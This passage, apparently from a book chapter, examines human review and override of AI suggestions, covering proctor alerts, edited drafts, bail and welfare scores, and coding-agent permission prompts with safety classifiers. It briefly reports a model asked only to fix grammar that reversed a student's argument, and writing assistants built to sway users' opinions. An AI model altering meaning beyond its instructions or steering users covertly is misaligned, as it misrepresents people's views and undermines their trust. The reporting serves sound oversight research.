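An organisation can also require reviewers to find their own evidence before they accept a suggestion. In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Duolingo researchers Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee tested this on the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home and universities use in admissions. An AI model flags possible copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. Human reviewers, called proctors, then watch the recording and decide whether to uphold the alert.

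They selected 170 past sessions in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found any cheating, attached false copy-typing alerts, and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors didn't know about the experiment, and it didn't affect anyone's test result. In early 2025, the proctors rejected only 50% of the false alerts. According to Ortmann Lee, they had consistently scored above 90% on the company's usual accuracy checks, which had evidently not revealed the problem.

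In March 2025, Duolingo revised its guidelines. The old version listed irregular typing as evidence of copy-typing. But that was what the AI had supposedly detected, so a proctor could confirm an alert with the same signal that had triggered it. The new version replaced this criterion with the presence of an external resource and required proctors to see suspicious behaviour in the video before upholding an alert. In July, the researchers repeated the test with 170 other sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts.

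The rejection rate rose by 21 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms, not by 21% as Ortmann Lee writes. The 2025 paper presents telling proctors that an alert is only preliminary as part of the normal procedure, whereas she describes it as the change. The paper's comparison of the old and new guidelines contains only the changes about evidence.

The researchers compared the two versions in periods several months apart, with different sessions and a redesigned test, and did not assign proctors at random. Something other than the guidelines may therefore have contributed to the improvement. The results also differed widely between groups of test takers. Under the old guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of false alerts about Western test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers. Under the new ones, the figures were 87% and 71%. Each of these groups had only 17 to 30 people,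 but an organisation that checks only the overall rate could miss a serious unfairness.

Stricter rules may also let more cheating through. Proctors rejected 9% of genuine alerts (those the AI raised in normal use) under the old guidelines and 13% under the new ones. Nobody knows how many of these alerts were correct. If 18% were false, and proctors rejected those at the same rates as the planted ones (50% under the old guidelines, 71% under the new) while upholding every correct alert, they would have rejected 9% and 13% of all genuine alerts, as observed. In that case, the new guidelines would have let no additional cheating through. But the same figures would also fit a smaller share of false alerts and some wrongly rejected correct ones. Duolingo could check for this by planting recordings of staged cheating among the real sessions.

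A required check works only if the question is clear. Ortmann Lee gives the example of an AI that detects headphones, which test takers are not allowed to wear. If it flags a hearing aid and the only question on the screen is whether to uphold the alert, the proctor will rightly answer no. But the system may then record that the AI misread the image, although the hearing aid looks like a headphone. She recommends asking separately whether the AI identified the object correctly and whether the test taker broke a rule. She also recommends matching required checks to the stakes, because they take time and people who must confirm every trivial step soon start clicking yes without looking.

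## Suggestions that can be edited

In most of the examples so far, the suggestion was a single answer, such as a cost category or a diagnosis, which the person kept or replaced. When a co-pilot suggests text, the person can also keep part of it and change the rest. Suppose the shop owner's program drafts an email telling a customer that his lamp will arrive on Tuesday, when it will arrive on Thursday. She rewrites the greeting, which was stiff but harmless, and sends the email without correcting the day.

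Editing makes an imperfect suggestion useful, because the reviewer can correct one word instead of starting again. But it also makes review harder, because the reviewer has to check a whole draft for faults instead of judging a single answer, such as a category. An edit proves only that the reviewer read the part they changed.

### Five forms

| Form | What the person has to read | What the person can undo | Record of who wrote what |
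|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | A few words or lines, before accepting them | The whole insertion, straight away | None in the text; the program may log the suggestion and the keystroke |
| Partial acceptance | The suggestion, up to the point where it goes wrong | Each accepted piece | Only a log of the exact words accepted |
| Marked changes against an original | Each deletion and insertion, and the text around it | Each change separately | Marks with a name and date, until someone accepts them and they disappear |
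| Several alternatives | All of them, and how they differ | The choice, until further edits build on it | The chosen text; the others only if the program logs them |
| Draft revised by instruction | The whole new draft, since any part may have changed | The whole revision, along with any later edits | The instructions, but often not which words each one changed |

Inline completion works in prose much as it does in GitHub Copilot. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of help with writing thank-you messages, a suggestion appears when the writer stops typing for about a second.

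Code editors now also suggest changes away from the cursor. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a model that can propose several linked edits at once. If a programmer renames a parameter, the editor can offer the same change on later lines and in another file. The programmer accepts these edits one at a time by pressing Tab, so stopping halfway leaves the code with two names for the same parameter.

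Some editors let people accept only the next word or line of a suggestion. Without that option, people accept the whole suggestion and delete what they don't want. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, one participant accepted a whole sentence and then deleted more than half of it.

People are less likely to settle for a suggestion when they can see an alternative. *Copilot Ergonomics* (Bouzoukas, 2025) recommends showing two options that differ in substance. If almost nobody picks the second, they are probably too similar. It also recommends putting accepted changes into a draft, with a separate step to publish it, because an undo button can't recall an email that has already been sent.

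An instruction such as "make this shorter" is quick to type, but the model may change more than the writer wanted. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a tool that reduces this risk by letting the writer mark which passage the AI may edit and which words it must leave alone.

### Choosing the size of a suggestion

Larger suggestions save more typing. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), people who got a draft of the whole message finished significantly faster than people writing alone, but people who got single sentences did not. Choosing between suggestions may have used up the time they saved. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) found that paragraph suggestions increased writing speed and sentence suggestions did not, but the AI had more influence on the final text when it suggested paragraphs.

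A large draft also moves the work from typing to reading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies.

Small changes are easier to check one by one, but this can hide how they interact. Suppose the shop's returns notice reads: "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. Special orders arrive within 2 weeks." The program suggests two changes:

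- Replace "delivery" with "purchase", so that staff can check the date on the receipt.
- Replace "2 weeks" with "6 weeks", because the supplier has become slower.

With only the first change, customers still have at least 16 days to return a special order after it arrives, and with only the second, they have 30. With both, the return period can end 12 days before the order arrives, so the owner could approve each change for a good reason and still publish a notice that makes no sense.

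A document with n suggested changes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of changes that could conflict, so 20 changes make 190 pairs. If the document's owner accepts some changes and rejects others, she may also produce a text that nobody has read as a whole. A program can reduce the risk by grouping changes that depend on each other and by showing her the clean final text before she publishes it. Programmers can also test the combined code, but a document such as a returns notice has no equivalent test.

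Reading a whole draft makes conflicts easier to notice, but it doesn't solve the problem of omissions, which may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Edit distance

Edit distance measures how much one text differs from another. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, counted in characters or words. Analysts often convert it into a similarity score, for example:

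similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Take the sentence "The shop may refund customers within 14 days", which has eight words.

| New version | Edit distance in words | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop **shall** refund customers within 14 days | 1 | 0.875 | The shop now has to pay |
| **Within 14 days** the shop may refund customers | 6 | 0.25 | None |

The first version takes one substitution. The second takes six edits, ignoring capital letters, with three deletions at the end and three insertions at the start. The harmless change therefore measures six times as large as the one that creates a legal duty. A rewritten paragraph could have an edit distance of 100 and still leave everyone's obligations the same.

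AI models also make small edits that reverse the meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because their "perks" did not outweigh their "cons". A Claude Haiku model instructed to correct only the grammar kept this conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's reason.

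*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that doctors correct names and doses in AI-drafted notes and turn long paragraphs into lists. Correcting a dose may change only one character and prevent serious harm, while reformatting a paragraph as a list may change dozens of words without affecting treatment. A program that highlights changes should therefore draw attention to any change in a number, name, date, negation or word that expresses uncertainty, such as "may", however short the change is.

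### How drafts influence writers

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those with an assistant biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing in schools moved people's opinions nearly half a point towards its side on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions. A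 plain list of the same arguments had less effect.

The second experiment covered four other topics and recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who used an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had made the assistants biased on purpose and measured only short-term effects, so an ordinary assistant may have a weaker influence.

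In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions, to learn how this influence works. Many had started judging the AI's ideas before they finished forming their own. They often reworded a suggestion but kept its central point. They felt in control because they could always change the text later, so being able to edit may make people more willing to accept a suggestion.

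People often leave editable suggestions unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version based on the person's rating of the proposal, list of reasons or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually very little, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

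Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. But the comparison is with each writer's own paragraph, which may have expressed their opinion badly. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

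Warnings didn't make people edit more in this experiment either. Röttger and colleagues had more success generating several paragraphs and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But as with cognitive forcing, people liked the safer design less, and the share of cases in which they preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%.

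Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. In their experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on AI wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness. The results may differ because Röttger's models were given the writer's opinion to express, whereas Abdulhai's participants could ask for an essay without stating one. The heavy users also chose to rely on the AI, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

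### Similarity between writers

AI drafts can also make different people's writing more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

Editing restores some of the variety that is lost when people use AI drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but they remained closer to the AI's style and were more alike than texts people wrote alone. Participants didn't notice the difference in style, and rated their edited texts as just as true to themselves as their unaided ones. The study had only two unaided texts per person, on different subjects, so it may have underestimated how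 well people restored their own style.

Incentives also affect how much of the AI's text people keep. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality. In an experiment with 400 people writing product pitches, those paid for originality copied less of the AI's text and produced more varied work, though still less varied than the work of people without AI. A smaller experiment with short stories had similar but inconclusive results. The more original texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

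The kind of help may also matter. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people's texts became more similar to the AI's mainly when it gave them a finished answer, and less so when it gave them a partial structure to build on. But the two kinds of help were used for different writing tasks, so the task may explain the difference.

### Gains in speed and quality

People who defend drafting help can point to large gains. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) cites a 2023 trial by Noy and Zhang in which professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks 37% faster and received 18% higher quality ratings. In the British experiment, readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts for an invented conference, and reviewers' decisions did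 not depend on whether a person or an AI had written the original.

In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), an AI tool produced first drafts of summaries for two drug applications in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with about 100 hours by hand. The 100-hour figure is an estimate, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to turn a first draft into a finished document.

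Other studies found much smaller savings. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that people took about 31% of their text from the AI but saved only about 7.5% of their time, partly because they stopped to read its suggestions. In Jo and Raghavan's study, people writing stories took 18.6 minutes with AI and 20.6 minutes without it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians rarely used AI drafts in practice, nearly always edited those they did use, and didn't consistently save time.

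AI help can be worthwhile even if it makes the work take longer. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), ten people wrote replies to hateful posts. Their replies took 54% longer to write with AI but received higher average ratings on all five measures of quality.

A simple calculation helps explain why the savings vary so much. Let w be the time it takes to write the text alone, r the time to read a draft, e the time to edit a usable draft, and q the share of drafts so poor that the person starts again. Drafts save time on average if:

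r < (1 − q)(w − e)

If a letter takes ten minutes to write, and a draft of it takes two minutes to read and three to edit, drafts save time as long as fewer than 71% are unusable. If a reply takes 60 seconds to write, and a draft takes 30 to read and 15 to edit, the limit is 33%, so drafts of short messages must be usable much more often. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), 58% of AI-assisted texts needed little or no editing, but 25% needed major rewriting.

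### Recording who wrote what

People can't reliably remember later what they wrote themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When they had come up with an idea with the AI but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both alone. For someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, that would mean being right about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

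An organisation that needs to know who wrote a text should record this automatically. The finished text isn't enough, and comparing versions has limits because, as Xiao points out, correcting a word and deleting it to write a new one can leave the same text before and after. Xiao's tool saves each request with the text before and after it, and has the AI report which old words became which new ones. Software checks that the reported edits reproduce the new text, but it can't check that the AI understood the request or that the result is correct.

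*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that records typing and the use of its built-in AI. The platform can replay a session and issue a sealed certificate for someone else to check. It also tries to distinguish human typing from automated typing, but someone who retypes an AI's answer from another screen would still produce human typing.

A record of who wrote the words also doesn't show who had the idea. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, therefore traces each point separately to a person, an AI or both. The origin of ideas matters for co-pilots because people can reject a suggestion and still write about its subject, as some of Bhat's interviewees did to argue against the AI. A log of accepted text would credit those passages entirely to the writer, even though the AI had chosen the topic.

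## How override works and how people use it

A reviewer who can't fix a suggestion by editing it has to override it. Overriding means making a different decision from the one the system suggested, or stopping or reversing one of its actions. Each needs its own control. Suppose the shop owner's bookkeeping program also prepares payments to suppliers, which leave her account once she approves them.

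| Kind of override | Example | What the builder has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a suggestion | She leaves a proposed payment unanswered | A rule that silence never counts as approval, and a list of open items so that she doesn't forget the invoice |
| Replacing it | She changes the amount from €840 to €480 | A field for her own answer right beside the accept button |
| Reversing an action | She cancels a payment she approved ten minutes ago | A history of actions, and a delay before any action that nobody can undo |
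| Stopping the system | She halts a run of 30 payments after noticing a wrong account number | A stop control that works even if the AI doesn't respond, and a list of the payments already made |

If a payment has already left the user's bank, an undo button changes only her books. The software's builder can hold each payment for an hour so that she has time to cancel it, although this delays urgent payments. A stop button also can't reverse payments already sent. If she presses it after 12 of 30 payments have gone out, she still has to recover those 12 one at a time.

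The person also needs the authority to override. If his boss expects him to approve whatever the program proposes, he has no real power to reject it, even with an override button. This can happen even where the law requires that he have that power, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. He also needs to be able to refer decisions to someone else. If he doubts a payment but doesn't know the supplier, he should be able to pass it to the owner instead of having to approve or reject it himself.

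Many overrides are partial. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians may follow only parts of a recommendation, and that even a wrong AI diagnosis may prompt a test that helps the patient. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" can't record such decisions correctly.

### Asking for a reason

An override can take one tap, like an acceptance, or the program can prompt for a justification first. The prompt may make the person think, and the builder can learn from the answer what went wrong, but it also makes accepting easier than overriding.

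A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and the reviewer puts the chance that the suggestion is wrong at q. Following a wrong suggestion costs her 1 unit of blame, overriding a right one costs her k units, and writing a justification costs her e units of effort. Overriding is then the cheaper choice for her only if:

q > (k + e) / (1 + k)

If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding a suggestion bring equal blame, and the user doesn't have to explain an override, she overrides whenever she thinks the suggestion is more likely wrong than right. If she has to justify each override, and doing so bothers her a fifth as much as the blame for wrongly accepting, she overrides only when she thinks the suggestion is more than 60% likely to be wrong. If wrongly overriding also brings four times as much blame as wrongly accepting, this threshold rises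 to 84%.

A higher threshold for overriding can help where people override too many correct suggestions, as the doctors in the knee study did. It is dangerous where wrong suggestions do serious harm. There, a designer can instead ask for a justification before acceptance, as Duolingo did with the proctors who review its AI's alerts.

Prescribing software in hospitals often has doctors pick their reason for overriding an alert from a short list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected the reasons doctors gave in 23 studies of medication alerts. Hospitals need to respond differently to different reasons.

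| Doctor's reason | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| The allergy record is wrong | Correct the record |
| The patient has tolerated the drug before | Consider hiding this alert for this patient |
| The benefit outweighs the risk | Keep the alert, and offer a pharmacist's opinion |
| The doctor will monitor the patient | Check that someone has ordered the tests |
| "Other", with no explanation | Ask doctors which reasons the list lacks |

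The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Planning to monitor protects the patient only if someone does it. Doctors can also pick a reason as automatically as they dismiss an alert. To collect reasons without discouraging overrides, designers can ask for a reason on the same random percentage of acceptances and overrides.

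### Medication alerts based on rules

Most medication alerts come from fixed rules, such as warning the doctor when the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The studies' reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. In one outpatient study, 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% for alerts about drug interactions.

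A high override rate can reflect bad alerts, careless doctors or both. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 80% of those overrides are appropriate, they have correctly dismissed 720 alerts but also dismissed 180 that they should have heeded. Poly and colleagues report that all five of the studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

Many alerts are of little use. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, although the researchers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The centre's redesign cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept the system.

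Doctors sometimes override alerts selectively rather than by reflex. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but the paper's figures imply a rate of only 4% for other patients. The doctors were probably using what they knew about the patient, though having tolerated a drug before doesn't guarantee that it is safe now.

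### Sepsis alerts based on AI predictions

An AI prediction is harder to judge than a rule-based alert. A doctor can check straight away whether a patient has an allergy, but not whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital also has to choose how high the predicted risk must be before staff get an alert.

In an independent test, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The model also tended to detect what doctors already suspected. It identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% when tested only on data from before anyone had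 ordered a blood culture.

Many hospitals let staff mute these alerts for a while, which overrides suggestions the system hasn't made yet. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting and found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early, so muting after those alarms can hide later alerts that would have been correct.

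Clinicians may have more reason to act on alerts from a better system. In a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for patients whose alert clinicians acted on within three hours than for patients whose alert they left unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

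### Judges and risk scores

In parts of the United States, judges see a risk score and a recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Most of these tools use older statistical formulas rather than machine learning (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*).

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a tool's recommendation, either cash bail or release on a signature, in about half of the cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. After seeing the recommendation, the judge rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for release.

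The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following all of them would have been worse, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended if released. The judge's overrides therefore improved on the tool, though one judge's results are weak evidence about other judges.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that most of them predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, counting how many released defendants missed court or were rearrested. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if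 released, so the study estimated it from similar defendants who had, more or less by chance, come before more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court couldn't have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence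 while on release.

These results may be compatible with those from Wisconsin. Comparing judges and an algorithm at the same release rate tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk, while the Wisconsin trial also counted the harm from a tool that recommended cash bail too readily. A score can rank people well even if the recommendations attached to it are too harsh. A judge could correct for this by releasing more people with middling scores, without having to guess which scores are wrong.

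### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people notice wrong scores. Since 2016, workers on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The program labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, which workers could skip only with a supervisor's approval. The fault made the program miscalculate some inputs, so some calls had the wrong score.

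*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers investigated only 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, overriding the label on about a third despite the approval rule. They investigated 57% of the calls that had the label only because of the fault.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the families they investigated after underscored calls went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated.

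The workers could look up the same records the program used, and they had learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that workers who start out with the program may not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners in the county investigated more calls than junior ones, even when the calls and scores were similar.

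A newer trial provides better evidence that letting social workers decide how to use a score can help children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score (N = 4,681). The score didn't trigger any mandatory investigations. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores.

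The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of searching a family's history, leaving more attention for recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but testing the algorithm alone was legally and practically impossible. The teams' discussions may help explain why they used their discretion better than most of the bail judges, who usually decided alone from a written report.

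### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval so often that many users stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Many users had turned the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without permission checks.

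Most requests concern routine commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore tested whether people catch dangerous ones. During a coding task, it showed each of 1,053 paid testers one request whose text it had replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

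A classifier that automatically checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six testers caught a command that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Even so, these reasons don't easily explain such a large gap.

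In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Routine actions now run without the user's approval, while the classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

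With this change, a human no longer makes the final decision on routine actions. A builder who wants to keep people involved in decisions could ask them to make fewer, larger ones. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But they may reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous plan.

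### When override exists only on paper

Workload can make an override button useless. If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer can check at most 160 suggestions in an eight-hour day. If she must clear 400, she has to accept the other 240 without a proper check. An organisation can do this calculation before it introduces a system, and then hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases.

Deference is harder to predict. The inexperienced radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions usually followed a suggestion even when it was wrong. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and they cite a study in which the influence of recommendations declined over time. Judges are used to forming their own view of a case, whereas someone without an independent view has little reason to reject a suggestion with a confidence score of 96%.

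People may also follow a suggestion to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges get less blame for a bad outcome if an algorithm recommended the decision. In the model above, that is the same as a high k.

More scrutiny of decision-makers doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They soon went back to deciding as they had before, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

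### Loss of skill

A person who has lost the skill to do a task unaided may no longer recognise when to override the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

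In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a response to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend practicing regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In a reply published alongside, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as generating a hypothesis and called for better trials.

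Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
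|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. However, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, reports no deskilling in another study, but the doctors in that study alternated between examinations with and without AI, which makes the effects hard to separate.

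None of these studies settles Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Nobody yet knows how well doctors who learn with AI from the start will notice its errors.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system causes harm, the person who could have overridden it may take the blame even if they had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

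In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. If a developer approved such a command and destroyed a company's data, the company could point to the click and blame the developer, but a different developer probably wouldn't have prevented the loss.

One objection is that many people who work with these systems do have real control. The bail judges were free to reject any recommendation, and often did. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because of someone else's crime should answer for that decision. Albright's findings also suggest that using an algorithm can shift blame away from the person who follows it.

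Another objection is that people may take less care if nobody holds them responsible. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But the election study shows that pressure can change people's decisions without improving the results. Pressure also doesn't give a reviewer more than 72 seconds per case.

Elish also doesn't specify how much control a person must have before blame is fair. An organisation can get some evidence by planting errors in reviewers' normal work, as Duolingo did, and counting how many they catch. If most competent reviewers miss a certain kind of error, responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed the review or set the workload. If nearly all of them catch it, the organisation has better grounds for holding a reviewer who misses it responsible.

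## Acceptance tracking: what is counted and what it shows

Software companies log what people do with a co-pilot's suggestions. They use these logs to report how well the co-pilot is doing, choose which suggestions to show and train the next model. They usually start with the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people accept, because they can calculate it from the log alone. But the rate can be high because the suggestions are good or because nobody checks them.

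### What to log

| Event | What to record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The suggestion, its confidence score, the time and the model version | Comparing one version with the next |
| Time on screen | Seconds until the person decides or the suggestion disappears | Spotting decisions too quick for anyone to have read the suggestion |
| Accepted | Whether the person took all of it or part | Not counting one accepted word as a whole paragraph |
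| Edited | The text before and after | Seeing what the program gets wrong |
| Rejected | Whether the person dismissed it or ignored it, and what they chose instead | Telling a wrong suggestion from a badly timed one |
| Later changed | What changed, when, and who changed it | Finding errors that someone noticed afterwards |

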